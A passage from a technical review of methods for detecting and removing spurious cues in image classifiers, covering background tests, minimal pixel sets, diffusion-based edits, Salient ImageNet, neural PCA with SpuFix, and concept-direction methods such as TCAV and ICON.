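The same-class set controls for the effects of cutting and pasting. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 20 points when the pasted background is misleading and 14 points when it fits the class, so only the remaining 6 points reflect what the background shows. For the network trained on the nine classes, the difference between the two sets is 14 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the first network relied less on backgrounds. Neither its larger training set nor its finer classes seemed to be the reason.

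The same study also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over a large choice of backgrounds, and the single most misleading insect background worked on 52% of the other objects. The study also reported that about 35% of the images required their background for a correct answer. However, the researchers tested whether the network could classify the object alone by placing it on a random background, so an image would count as needing its original background if the random one happened to mislead the network.

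Retraining gives further evidence that the networks had learned to use backgrounds. A network trained on images with random backgrounds was 17 percentage points more accurate on such images than one trained on the originals. On backgrounds with no object, the random-background network scored about 15%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing, whereas networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40% to 50%. However, it was less accurate on the original photographs.

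### The smallest set of pixels

All these tests require someone to decide in advance where the object ends. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead searched for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that keeps the classifier confident when everything else is blank:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.9. The search repeatedly blanks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, so the pixels that most affect the prediction remain longest. For large images, a faster version uses gradients to blank many pixels at a time.

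On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough on average for a classifier to reach 99% confidence. An ImageNet network needed 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and the remaining pixels were often near the image border. For one picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the outline of the plate and the table. This resembles the waffle example, although it is a single picture and the network labeled it correctly. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see whole images.

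To test whether erratic answers to mostly blank images could explain this result, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. A ResNet20 trained this way reached 92.5% accuracy on the selected pixels of test images, the same as a network trained and tested on whole images. With random pixels, it reached 50%. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns of the dataset.

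The pixel selection may account for some of this result. The first network's prediction determines which pixels are kept, so the second network could infer that prediction from their arrangement. That would let it match the first network's accuracy, as it did.

A small set of pixels can be sufficient for a classifier to assign a label, but the classifier also uses other evidence. Pixels selected with one ResNet18 kept that network at 95% accuracy, but another ResNet18 trained on the same data scored only 26% on them. Many different sets may be sufficient for the same image. If a few berry pixels alone kept a classifier's confidence in the waffle label at 90%, this would suggest that berries can trigger the label, but the waffle's grid might too.

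### Edits with generative models

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, can make more realistic changes than grey boxes or scattered pixels. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one to edit photographs from the 15 Hard ImageNet classes. A captioning program describes the photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. A filter rejects changes to the labelled object. The diffusion model then regenerates the photograph from the new caption, keeping as much of the original as possible.

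| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated without a change | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Changes to the background had the largest effect, but the average losses of 4 to 8 points are weak evidence of spurious features. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label no longer plausible for 5% of them, which could explain a good part of the loss. The patterns within single classes are more useful. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers, and few people would have thought to test dog breed as a cue.

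*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) steers a diffusion model with the classifier's own internal features. It adjusts the starting noise and the text input until the generated image raises or lowers a chosen feature, and penalises changes to the object. One feature that earlier annotators had marked as spurious for "fiddler crab" responded to sand. In one photograph, lowering this feature removed the sand, left the crab almost unchanged and cut the probability of "fiddler crab" from 93% to 4%. Removing dry grass from a picture of a prairie chicken cut the probability of "prairie chicken" from 87% to 1%.

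Augustin and colleagues take these results as a strong sign that sand and dry grass are harmful features. But the animal remains in every version of the picture, so the edits show only that the classifier needs the cue. To test whether a cue is sufficient, the researchers used pictures of other things. For example, changing the surface of the water around an alligator raised the probability of "great white shark" from 9% to 41% and made shark the predicted class, even though the alligator was still in view.

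They also found that one version of CLIP labelled generated pictures of waffles "waffle iron" with a probability of almost 100%. It did the same with two real photographs of waffles from the web, while a network trained on ImageNet's labels gave "waffle iron" a probability of 18% for one and 2% for the other. CLIP labels images by comparing them with the text of each class name, so the error probably comes from the word "waffle" in "waffle iron" rather than from a visual cue such as berries.

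The method of Weng and colleagues, also from 2024, comes closest to the four-cell test. It adds or removes a cue the experimenter already suspects. A second classifier, trained to recognise the cue, guides the diffusion model, and an automatic mask restores the original pixels wherever the edit changed little. The researchers trained classifiers on data in which the cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the negative cases, respectively. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added, on average, to the probability of the positive class.

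| Task and cue | Removing: 100% | 75% | 50% | Adding: 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 40 | 14 | −1 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 4 | 1 | −1 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 15 | 1 | −4 | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Age, smile | 36 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 4 | −4 |

At 50%, the cue carries no information about the label, and most effects are close to zero. This is good evidence that the larger effects come from what the classifiers learned and not from the editing. Studies should test both adding and removing the cue, because one that only removed chest drains would have found an effect of 4 points instead of 22.

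The paper's other measure, the average size of the change regardless of direction, is less reliable. For pacemakers, it was 15 points at 75% and still 12 points at 50%. Individual predictions evidently move up and down after an edit even when using the cue would not help the classifier.

### A teacher who judges the edits

An engineer who has no particular cue in mind can use the classifier to find which edits change its answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, on five datasets. An image editor searches for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch its answer. A teacher then compares the original and edited images and decides whether the edit changed the real evidence for the class.

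If the editor changed the classifier's label from "pancake" to "waffle" by adding berries, the teacher would see that the picture still showed a pancake. The engineer would then add the edited picture to the training set with the label "pancake" and retrain the classifier. The teacher has to know what a pancake is but does not have to think of berries beforehand.

This repair raised accuracy, averaged equally over the combinations of class and cue, on all five datasets, most of which had 1,000 training images. Accuracy rose from 51% to 80% for smiling faces with a planted copyright tag, and from 66% to 84% for microscope images of rat ovaries, where the cue was natural. The ovary task was to tell growing follicles from resting ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. An editor can change an object's size, which cannot be greyed out. Before the repair, the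 edits that switched the classifier's answer changed the size of the follicle, and afterwards they changed the cells.

As a control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that judged at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This mainly shows that wrong labels hurt the classifier. A better comparison is ordinary augmentation with the same diffusion model and no teacher. It raised accuracy on the copyright-tag faces only to 63% and did not help on the follicles.

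In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial correlation. An engineer who does not know what the cue is would not have such a network. Human teachers also improved the classifier, but the experiments compared teachers only on a synthetic dataset of grey squares.

The result also depends heavily on the editor. On tissue images from different hospitals, the researchers' preferred editor raised accuracy from 55% to 79%, while three others gave no improvement or made it worse. It is also slow, at about one image every 50 seconds. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, describe a faster method that edits the list of internal features $z$ of a large pre-trained model and then decodes it into a picture. If the classifier's score is $w^\top z$ and $v$ is a direction for one visual property, the method adds

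$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v}\,v$$

This edit exactly reverses the sign of the score while changing only that property. The method produced 12 faces or 64 simple synthetic images per second. Each direction affects many images in a similar way, so a person can judge the edits in groups rather than one by one.

On faces, 42% of the fast edits succeeded, compared with 92% for the slow editor. Bender and Morik counted an edit as successful only if it also changed the answer of a second network, which they had trained from scratch to imitate the classifier. This excludes invisible noise that fools one particular network. One possible reason for the lower success rate is that when a property has little influence on the score, $w^\top v$ is close to zero and the required change becomes enormous, which can push the features outside the range that the decoder can turn into a sensible picture.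 The repaired classifiers were still almost as good. On faces, the fast method closed 20% of the gap to perfect accuracy, and the slow editor closed 23%.

### Whether the editor can be trusted

The main objection to all these tests is that a classifier may react to the strangeness of an edited image rather than to the missing or added cue. LANCE partly addresses this by passing photographs through the editor without changing their content. Accuracy hardly dropped, so the process does not in itself confuse the classifiers. The editor could still leave traces when it makes a change, so edits of an irrelevant region are also necessary.

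A rise in the probability of "waffle" after adding berries to a pancake image is better evidence that the classifier relies on berries than a fall after removing them from a waffle image. Damage from editing an image can easily lower the probability of the correct class, but there is no obvious reason why it would raise the probability of "waffle" in particular. The evidence is stronger if adding mushrooms to the pancake image has no such effect.

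A harder problem is that the image editor may have learned the same associations from photographs as the classifier. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the diffusion model also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. An editor that adds berries to a pancake might likewise add a faint waffle grid. The experimenter would then attribute to the berries a change in the classifier's output that the grid caused. The risk is greater when a model generates the pictures with and without the cue separately, as in SpuriVerse, because nothing keeps the other details the same.

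For their medical images, Weng and colleagues trained the classifier that guides the edits only on patients with the disease, so it could not confuse the cue with the disease. They also confined the edits to a small area, but acknowledge that some edits still changed more than the cue. To test food images, an experimenter could train a berry detector on waffles alone and copy only the edited berries back into the original photograph. People who do not know the purpose of the test could then name the food in each picture, and the experimenter could discard any picture of a pancake that now looks like a waffle.

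## Finding the cue in the classifier's last layer

An experimenter usually has to suspect a cue before testing it by editing photographs. The experimenter can find candidates in the classifier's last layer, because each logit is a sum with one term per internal feature. In the toy classifier, the waffle logit is 2 × grid + 1 × berries + 0.5 × browned surface, and the positive weight on berries makes them a cue to test.

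A large weight alone proves little, since a feature that is never active on waffles contributes nothing to their score. Singla and Feizi therefore multiply each weight by the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every training waffle has a grid value of 3 and a browned-surface value of 2, and that half of them have a berry value of 4 and the rest 0. On average, the grid then contributes 6 points to the waffle logit, the berries 2 and the browned surface 1. An engineer who inspected the features from largest to smallest average contribution would reach the berries second.

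This ranking can reveal a cue that has not yet caused any mistakes, which a search through the classifier's mistakes cannot do. But it considers one class at a time, so it misses a feature's effect on the other classes. The browned surface adds 1 point to the waffle logit but 3 to the pancake logit, so on balance it counts against "waffle" even though its contribution to the waffle logit is positive.

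### Making a feature visible

In a real network, somebody has to work out what each feature responds to. The simplest way is to look at the training images that activate it most. If the top five images all show berries, the feature may respond to berries or to something else the images share, such as a white plate. A heatmap narrows this down by marking the region that activates the feature. Sometimes the region is still ambiguous. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires.

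Feature visualisation can resolve such cases. A program changes the pixels of an image step by step to increase the feature's value, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In the cougar picture, this made the wires more prominent.

With an ordinary network, the same procedure mostly produces noise, because many tiny pixel changes can raise a feature's value without adding anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore use adversarially robust networks. Training these networks involves repeatedly searching for the small pixel change that most increases the network's error, then teaching the network to label the altered image correctly. Tiny changes then have less effect on the network's features, so raising a feature's value tends to require adding a visible shape or texture.

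The robust ResNet-50 networks in the two main studies of this kind label only 57% to 58% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 81% for a well-trained ordinary ResNet-50. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that robust ResNets also depend more on backgrounds than ordinary ones do. A cue found in a robust network is therefore only a candidate until someone tests it on the classifier in use. People can also misread the visualisations.

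### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi applied this approach to 232 ImageNet classes, including those on which several existing models were most and least accurate. They took the five most important features for each class, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. For each pair, five paid workers saw the five images that activated the feature most strongly, with heatmaps and visualisations, next to a definition of the class and some example photographs. Each worker decided whether the feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious for that class. They found 160 spurious pairs, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature.

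On the Salient ImageNet website, all five workers agreed that the most important feature for "pretzel" responds to the pretzel, and none of that class's five features is spurious. The vote on feature 307, which responds to scoops of ice cream, was four to one. The dissenter wrote only "I think its correct", so the disagreement may have been a slip. For the class "plate", the workers judged a feature that responds to food to be spurious. This resembles the berry example with the roles reversed, because the food is the cue and the tableware is the object.

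The researchers then extended the labels to many more images without further human work. For each pair, they selected the 65 training images of the class with the highest feature values, about 5% of the class, and used the heatmaps to mark where the feature was. Another group of workers compared the strongest and weakest of these images and found that the heatmaps marked the same thing for 95% of the pairs.

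Singla and Feizi then added noise to the marked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. Noise on the food lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on plates by 32 percentage points, and noise on the fingers lowered its accuracy on band aids by 42. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5. Across all classes, the four types of ordinary network they tested were about as sensitive to noise in spurious regions as in core ones. These figures come from the images in which each cue is strongest, so the effect on a typical photograph of a plate could be much smaller.

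### All 1,000 classes and 89 models

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs core and 630 spurious. Heatmaps were again consistent for 95% of the pairs in a new check that drew images from the top 260 of each class instead of the top 65.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used these labels to sort photographs by how strongly they show the cues. The 630 spurious pairs involve 357 classes. For an image $x$ of class $c$, the spuriosity is

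$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ in the robust network, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. A score of 1 means that the cues are, on average, one standard deviation stronger than usual for the class. Otters in water come near the top of their class and otters on land near the bottom.

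The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of every class. All 89 models were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the cues were absent. The variance of this gap was about three times as large between classes as between models. The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on cues depends far more on a model's training data than on how it is trained.

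This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it only indirectly, because nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the training data hardly varied. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons. For example, if otters on land tend to be farther from the camera, every model would do worse on them, whatever it had learned about water. The results for CLIP models, which were trained on other data, do fit the conclusion, since these models did better on the low-ranked images than the general trend predicted.

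Evidence from a different method suggests that the network also matters. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used the last-layer weights of one ImageNet classifier to identify firemen as a cue for "fire truck". They then generated pictures of peafowl with and without firemen. Ten other ImageNet networks recognised every peafowl shown without firemen. With firemen in the picture, their accuracy ranged from 5% for AlexNet, a 2012 design, to 82% for a newer transformer. Some of the loss may come from the more crowded scene, but the wide range suggests that networks with the same training data can differ greatly in how easily a cue misleads them.

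To test a repair, Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap to less than 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, which is good evidence that the choice of images made the difference. The size of the remaining gap is less informative, because the researchers stopped training once it fell below 5 points, and the gap shrank partly because accuracy fell on the images with strong cues.

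In about 16% of the classes, the gap went the other way. Models were 54 points less accurate on the photographs of car wheels that showed the most car body, because the car body is also evidence for the car classes. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features were core features of some other class. If a food classifier had both "waffle" and "raspberry" on its list, raspberries could raise the waffle logit and still make the classifier miss a waffle covered by them. Some of these supposed errors are also labeling problems. In the five classes with the most extreme reversed gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked validation images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked.

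Wang and colleagues kept the feature extractor of a robust ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer for each task, which takes minutes. An engineer with a new set of food photographs could do the same instead of training a robust network from scratch. On Waterbirds, some of the most important features responded only to the background. On a collection of faces, one important feature for "male" responded to a suit and tie. However, the method inspects a separate network, not the engineer's own classifier, so it finds cues that are available in the photographs but that the classifier may not use.

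### Neural PCA

A single internal feature can respond to a mixture of things, such as berries and red napkins, so Neuhaus and colleagues look for combinations of features. They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and call their version neural PCA.

They begin with the separate terms that make up the logit of class $k$. The list $\psi_k(x)$ contains every feature multiplied by its weight, so its entries add up to the logit, apart from the constant $b_k$:

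$$\psi_k(x) = \big(w_{k1}\phi_1(x), \ldots, w_{kD}\phi_D(x)\big), \qquad f_k(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, \psi_k(x)\rangle + b_k$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and the angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. Next they average $\psi_k$ over the training images of the class, which gives $\bar\psi_k$, and compute the covariance matrix, which records how the terms vary together within the class:

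$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)^{T}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of training images of class $k$. The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, \ldots, v_D$, are directions at right angles to one another, and those with the largest eigenvalues capture the most variation. Together they can express any list of $D$ numbers, so

$$\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} c_l(x)\,v_l$$

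where $c_l(x)$ is the image's distance from the class average along direction $v_l$, counted as negative in the opposite direction. Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a formula for the logit:

$$f_k(x) = \underbrace{\langle \mathbf{1},\bar\psi_k\rangle + b_k}_{\text{average logit of the class}} + \sum_{l=1}^{D}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = c_l(x)\sum_{j=1}^{D} v_{lj}$$

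Here $v_{lj}$ is entry $j$ of $v_l$. Each $\alpha_l$ is how much component $l$ raises or lowers the logit relative to the average training image of the class.

The invented training waffles have weighted features of 6, 4 and 1 with berries, and 6, 0 and 1 without. The averages are 6, 2 and 1, so the average logit is 9. Only the second feature, berries, varies, so the first component consists of berries alone. It adds 2 points to the logit of a waffle with berries and subtracts 2 from that of a plain one, giving logits of 11 and 7.

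If every training waffle had berries, however, the berry term would not vary, and neural PCA would find no berry component. Singla and Feizi's ranking would still include berries, because they would add 4 points on average. Neural PCA is better suited to cues that appear in only part of a class. For hummingbirds, it found one component for clearly visible bird feeders, which appear in 15% of the training images, and another for partly visible feeders, which appear in a further 15%.

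### From components to harmful cues

The robust network has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variance and visualised each by starting from a plain grey image and changing it, within a fixed limit, to maximise $\alpha_l$. They then kept the ten components whose visualisations received the highest probability for that class.

Starting from a grey image matters because it contains no object. If maximising one component produces something like a bird feeder, and the network then labels the image a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably enough to trigger the label. Singla and Feizi's visualisations could not provide this evidence because they started from photographs that already showed the feature, usually along with the object.

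A machine learning researcher inspected the ten components for each class, along with the five training images that activated each component most and their heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if the visualisation mainly showed something other than the object, all five images contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

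The researchers then looked for real photographs of the cues without the objects. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and searched the top-ranked ones for pictures that did not contain the object but that the robust network and three ordinary ones still labelled as the object. They found graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves labelled "koala". OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures found there for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, so the researchers found more feeders on the photo site Flickr.

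They built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from such pictures, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that every photograph showed the cue and not the object, and a photograph qualified only if at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label. The set therefore shows that these mistakes happen on real photographs, but it cannot be used to measure how often, because the researchers selected pictures on which networks fail.

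A smaller test avoids this problem. The researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags without using any network to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These 21 errors in 30 photographs clearly show that the cues harm that network's predictions, although it is much less accurate than the classifiers people normally use.

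### Comparing classifiers on Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues compare classifiers by the probability that a random validation image of the object gets a higher score for the class than a random picture of the cue alone. This probability, called the AUC, is 1 if the classifier always scores the real object higher and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The robust network's AUC averaged 0.63 over the 100 classes. For "band aid" it was 0.25, so the network usually gave pictures of the cue a higher score than images of actual band aids.

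Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes did better, scoring 0.75 to 0.88. One vision transformer scored 0.850 with this training, but 0.917 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. These include flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can learn what these things are instead of treating them only as signs of something else. Adding a class for berries might help a waffle classifier for the same reason.

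A cue can still mislead a classifier that has a high AUC, because AUC compares scores and does not depend on which label scores highest. One large network had an AUC of 0.93 on "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill".

### The dispute over Salient ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues' main criticism of Salient ImageNet is that a feature its workers labelled spurious need not trigger the class by itself. The workers judged only where the feature was located. Flowers, for instance, contribute to the logit for "monarch butterfly", but the same internal feature is a core feature of "daisy", so the classifier might well label a picture of flowers alone "daisy". The noise tests do not show whether flowers alone would trigger "monarch butterfly", because the butterfly stays in the picture.

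They also object that the most important single features often duplicate one another. For "groom", four of the top five features had very similar top images, and the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Such duplicates leave less room for other cues. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's own network, the top five components for "hummingbird" included the feeder, which was not among the top five single features. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "cheeseburger".

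The totals of 630 and 322 spurious features therefore do not show that either method is more thorough. The studies used different networks, covered different numbers of candidates and addressed different questions. Neural PCA's stricter criteria can also miss cues. If berries only helped the classifier choose between waffles and pancakes, a generated picture of berries might receive a low probability of "waffle", and the selection step could discard the component before anyone saw it. Singla and Feizi's looser definition would keep such a cue.

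### SpuFix

Once people have marked the spurious components, Neuhaus and colleagues can remove their influence without retraining the network. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of these components from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. In the toy classifier, the berry component contributes +2 to the berry pancake, so SpuFix lowers its waffle logit from 5 to 3. Its pancake logit is 4, and the label becomes correct. The waffle logit of the bowl of berries falls from 4 to 2, but its pancake logit is only 1, so the classifier still answers "waffle", with a probability of 73% instead of 95%.

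The bowl keeps its label because SpuFix removes only the part of the berry contribution above the class average, and in this example the average waffle gets two points from berries. The method also does not change negative contributions. A plain waffle still scores two points below the average because it lacks berries, so SpuFix can reduce the number of images wrongly classified as waffles but does not help the classifier recognise waffles without berries.

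To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network's weighted features, $\tilde\psi_k$, that varies most closely with the spurious component of the robust one:

$$b_l^{(k)} \propto \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

They then cut the positive contributions along these directions. No one has to label anything again.

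| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

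SpuFix helped the robust network most and gave the other networks small but consistent gains. Those networks may rely less on these cues, or the matched directions may capture only part of their reliance. The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, which Neuhaus and colleagues consider mostly a good sign. In some test images of hockey pucks, for example, the puck is not visible, so the network could only have got the label right by using the cue.

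The table may overstate how well SpuFix works, because the researchers used the same component values to choose the test pictures and to repair the network. The 30 photographs collected without a network are again the better evidence. SpuFix cut the robust network's errors on these photographs from 21 to 7, and the remaining errors suggest that the marked components do not contain the whole cue.

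These networks all date from 2023 or earlier. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeated the test on seven of the classes with a vision transformer of a 2020 design. SpuFix raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.917. The study also tested removing one internal feature per class, such as one for graffiti, found by examining just one image with a sparse autoencoder. This raised the AUC to 0.904. Each repair lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The graffiti cue therefore also occurs outside the robust network in which Neuhaus and colleagues found it.

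*Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position in ImageNet photographs, notes that less is known about how well such repairs work when the object is small or off-centre. In a food photograph, for example, a waffle may occupy one corner behind a large bowl of berries. The grid would then add little to the waffle logit, and any berry contribution that SpuFix left in place could still decide the label.

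## Concept directions, sparse autoencoders and weight changes

Neural PCA combines features of the last layer because a single feature may respond to both berries and red napkins. Other methods look for meaningful combinations in earlier layers too, or compare the classifier's weights with words.

### From neurons to directions

Suppose one of a classifier's internal features, often called neurons, computes the strength of berries plus the strength of napkins, and another computes berries minus napkins. A photograph with berries at strength 2 and no napkin gives the values (2, 2), and one with a napkin at strength 2 and no berries gives (2, −2). The first neuron has the same value for both photographs, but half the sum of the two neurons equals the strength of the berries. Berries correspond to the direction (1, 1) and napkins to (1, −1), although neither has its own neuron.

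*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) summarises one proposed reason for such mixing. A network can represent more things than it has neurons if it represents each thing as a direction. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. The overlap does little damage if the things rarely appear together.

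### Concept activation vectors

To find a berry direction, an engineer can collect photographs with and without berries, record the values of all neurons in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to that classifier's boundary, pointing towards the berry photographs. The sensitivity of the waffle logit to berries is then

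$$S(x) = \nabla h_{\text{waffle}}(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's list of values for image $x$, $h_{\text{waffle}}$ is the part of the network that turns this list into the waffle logit, and $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1. A positive value means that a small step in the berry direction raises the waffle logit. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018 as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), summarise a class by the share of its photographs with positive sensitivity.

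In the toy classifier, the layer holds one value each for grid, berries and browned surface, so a perfect berry direction is (0, 1, 0). The sensitivity is 1 for every photograph, which gives a TCAV score of 100%. The score would still be 100% if the weight on berries were 0.01 instead of 1, because it is the share of photographs with positive sensitivity, regardless of size.

A more serious problem is that the berry direction may include other features, such as the waffle grid. Take a different classifier that ignores berries and computes the waffle logit as 2 × grid. Suppose 90% of the engineer's berry photographs show waffles but only 10% of the others do, and that waffles have a grid value of 3 and berries a value of 4, as before. A simple way to get a direction is to subtract the average for the other photographs from the average for the berry photographs, which gives 2.4 for the grid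 and 4 for berries. Once this direction is scaled to length 1, the classifier's "berry" sensitivity is about 1.03, slightly higher than that of the toy classifier, which does use berries.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that TCAV finds correlations and cannot confirm that a concept drives the classifier's decisions. This is a little too harsh, since the gradient does come from the classifier. But the gradient only predicts the effect of a step along $v$, and if $v$ is partly a grid direction, part of that effect is due to the grid.

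### Encoded but not used

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a concept from a layer's values. Even if a layer encodes berries and a probe can detect them, later layers may not use that information. Early layers preserve much of what is in the picture, whether or not it matters for the label. A probe may also succeed when the layer contains no berry information, by detecting waffles in a collection where most waffles have berries.

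Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested this with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network on images without any microscope lens, then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma test images. Across nine test sets, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose with it, to as much as 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes. Two kinds of CAV also gave the lens high scores. The network was the same every time, so the rise in the probe's score came from the choice of test images.

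Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together. An engineer would annotate a few hundred photographs for berries, syrup, cream and so on, and add the class label as one more variable. ICON finds the combination of these variables and the combination of neurons that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and repeats the search on what remains. It then divides the explained variance among the original variables. The variable with the largest weight in a combination goes first and takes everything it can explain, and each later one gets only what is left. For every layer $\ell$,

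$$\sum_{c} \text{Imp}_\ell(c) + \sigma_\ell^2 = 1$$

where $\text{Imp}_\ell(c)$ is the share of the layer's variance assigned to variable $c$, and $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the share that none of the variables explains.

For the network trained without lens images, ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers on all nine sets. Rane and colleagues also trained networks with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, and the lens's share of ICON's total for the concepts and classes in the final scores rose from about 0% to 43%. The network trained without lens images and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images both encoded it in their early layers, but only the second still encoded it near the end. On simulated images, where the researchers could calculate the correct answer, ICON's error in the penultimate layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives.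 In the final score, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

Retraining supported one of ICON's findings on real data. A network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans was right 60% of the time, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy dropped to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second network, which predicted age, a probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself, but follow-up tests found no sign that the predictions depended on either.

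ICON's rule for dividing shared variance reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real cue. If almost every waffle in the annotated photographs has berries and almost nothing else does, ICON may assign the berries' share to the label "waffle". Including plenty of plain waffles and berry pancakes would help prevent this. ICON cannot name a concept that nobody annotated, although a large unexplained share suggests that one is missing. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

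### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It rewrites a layer's values $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens and colleagues used,

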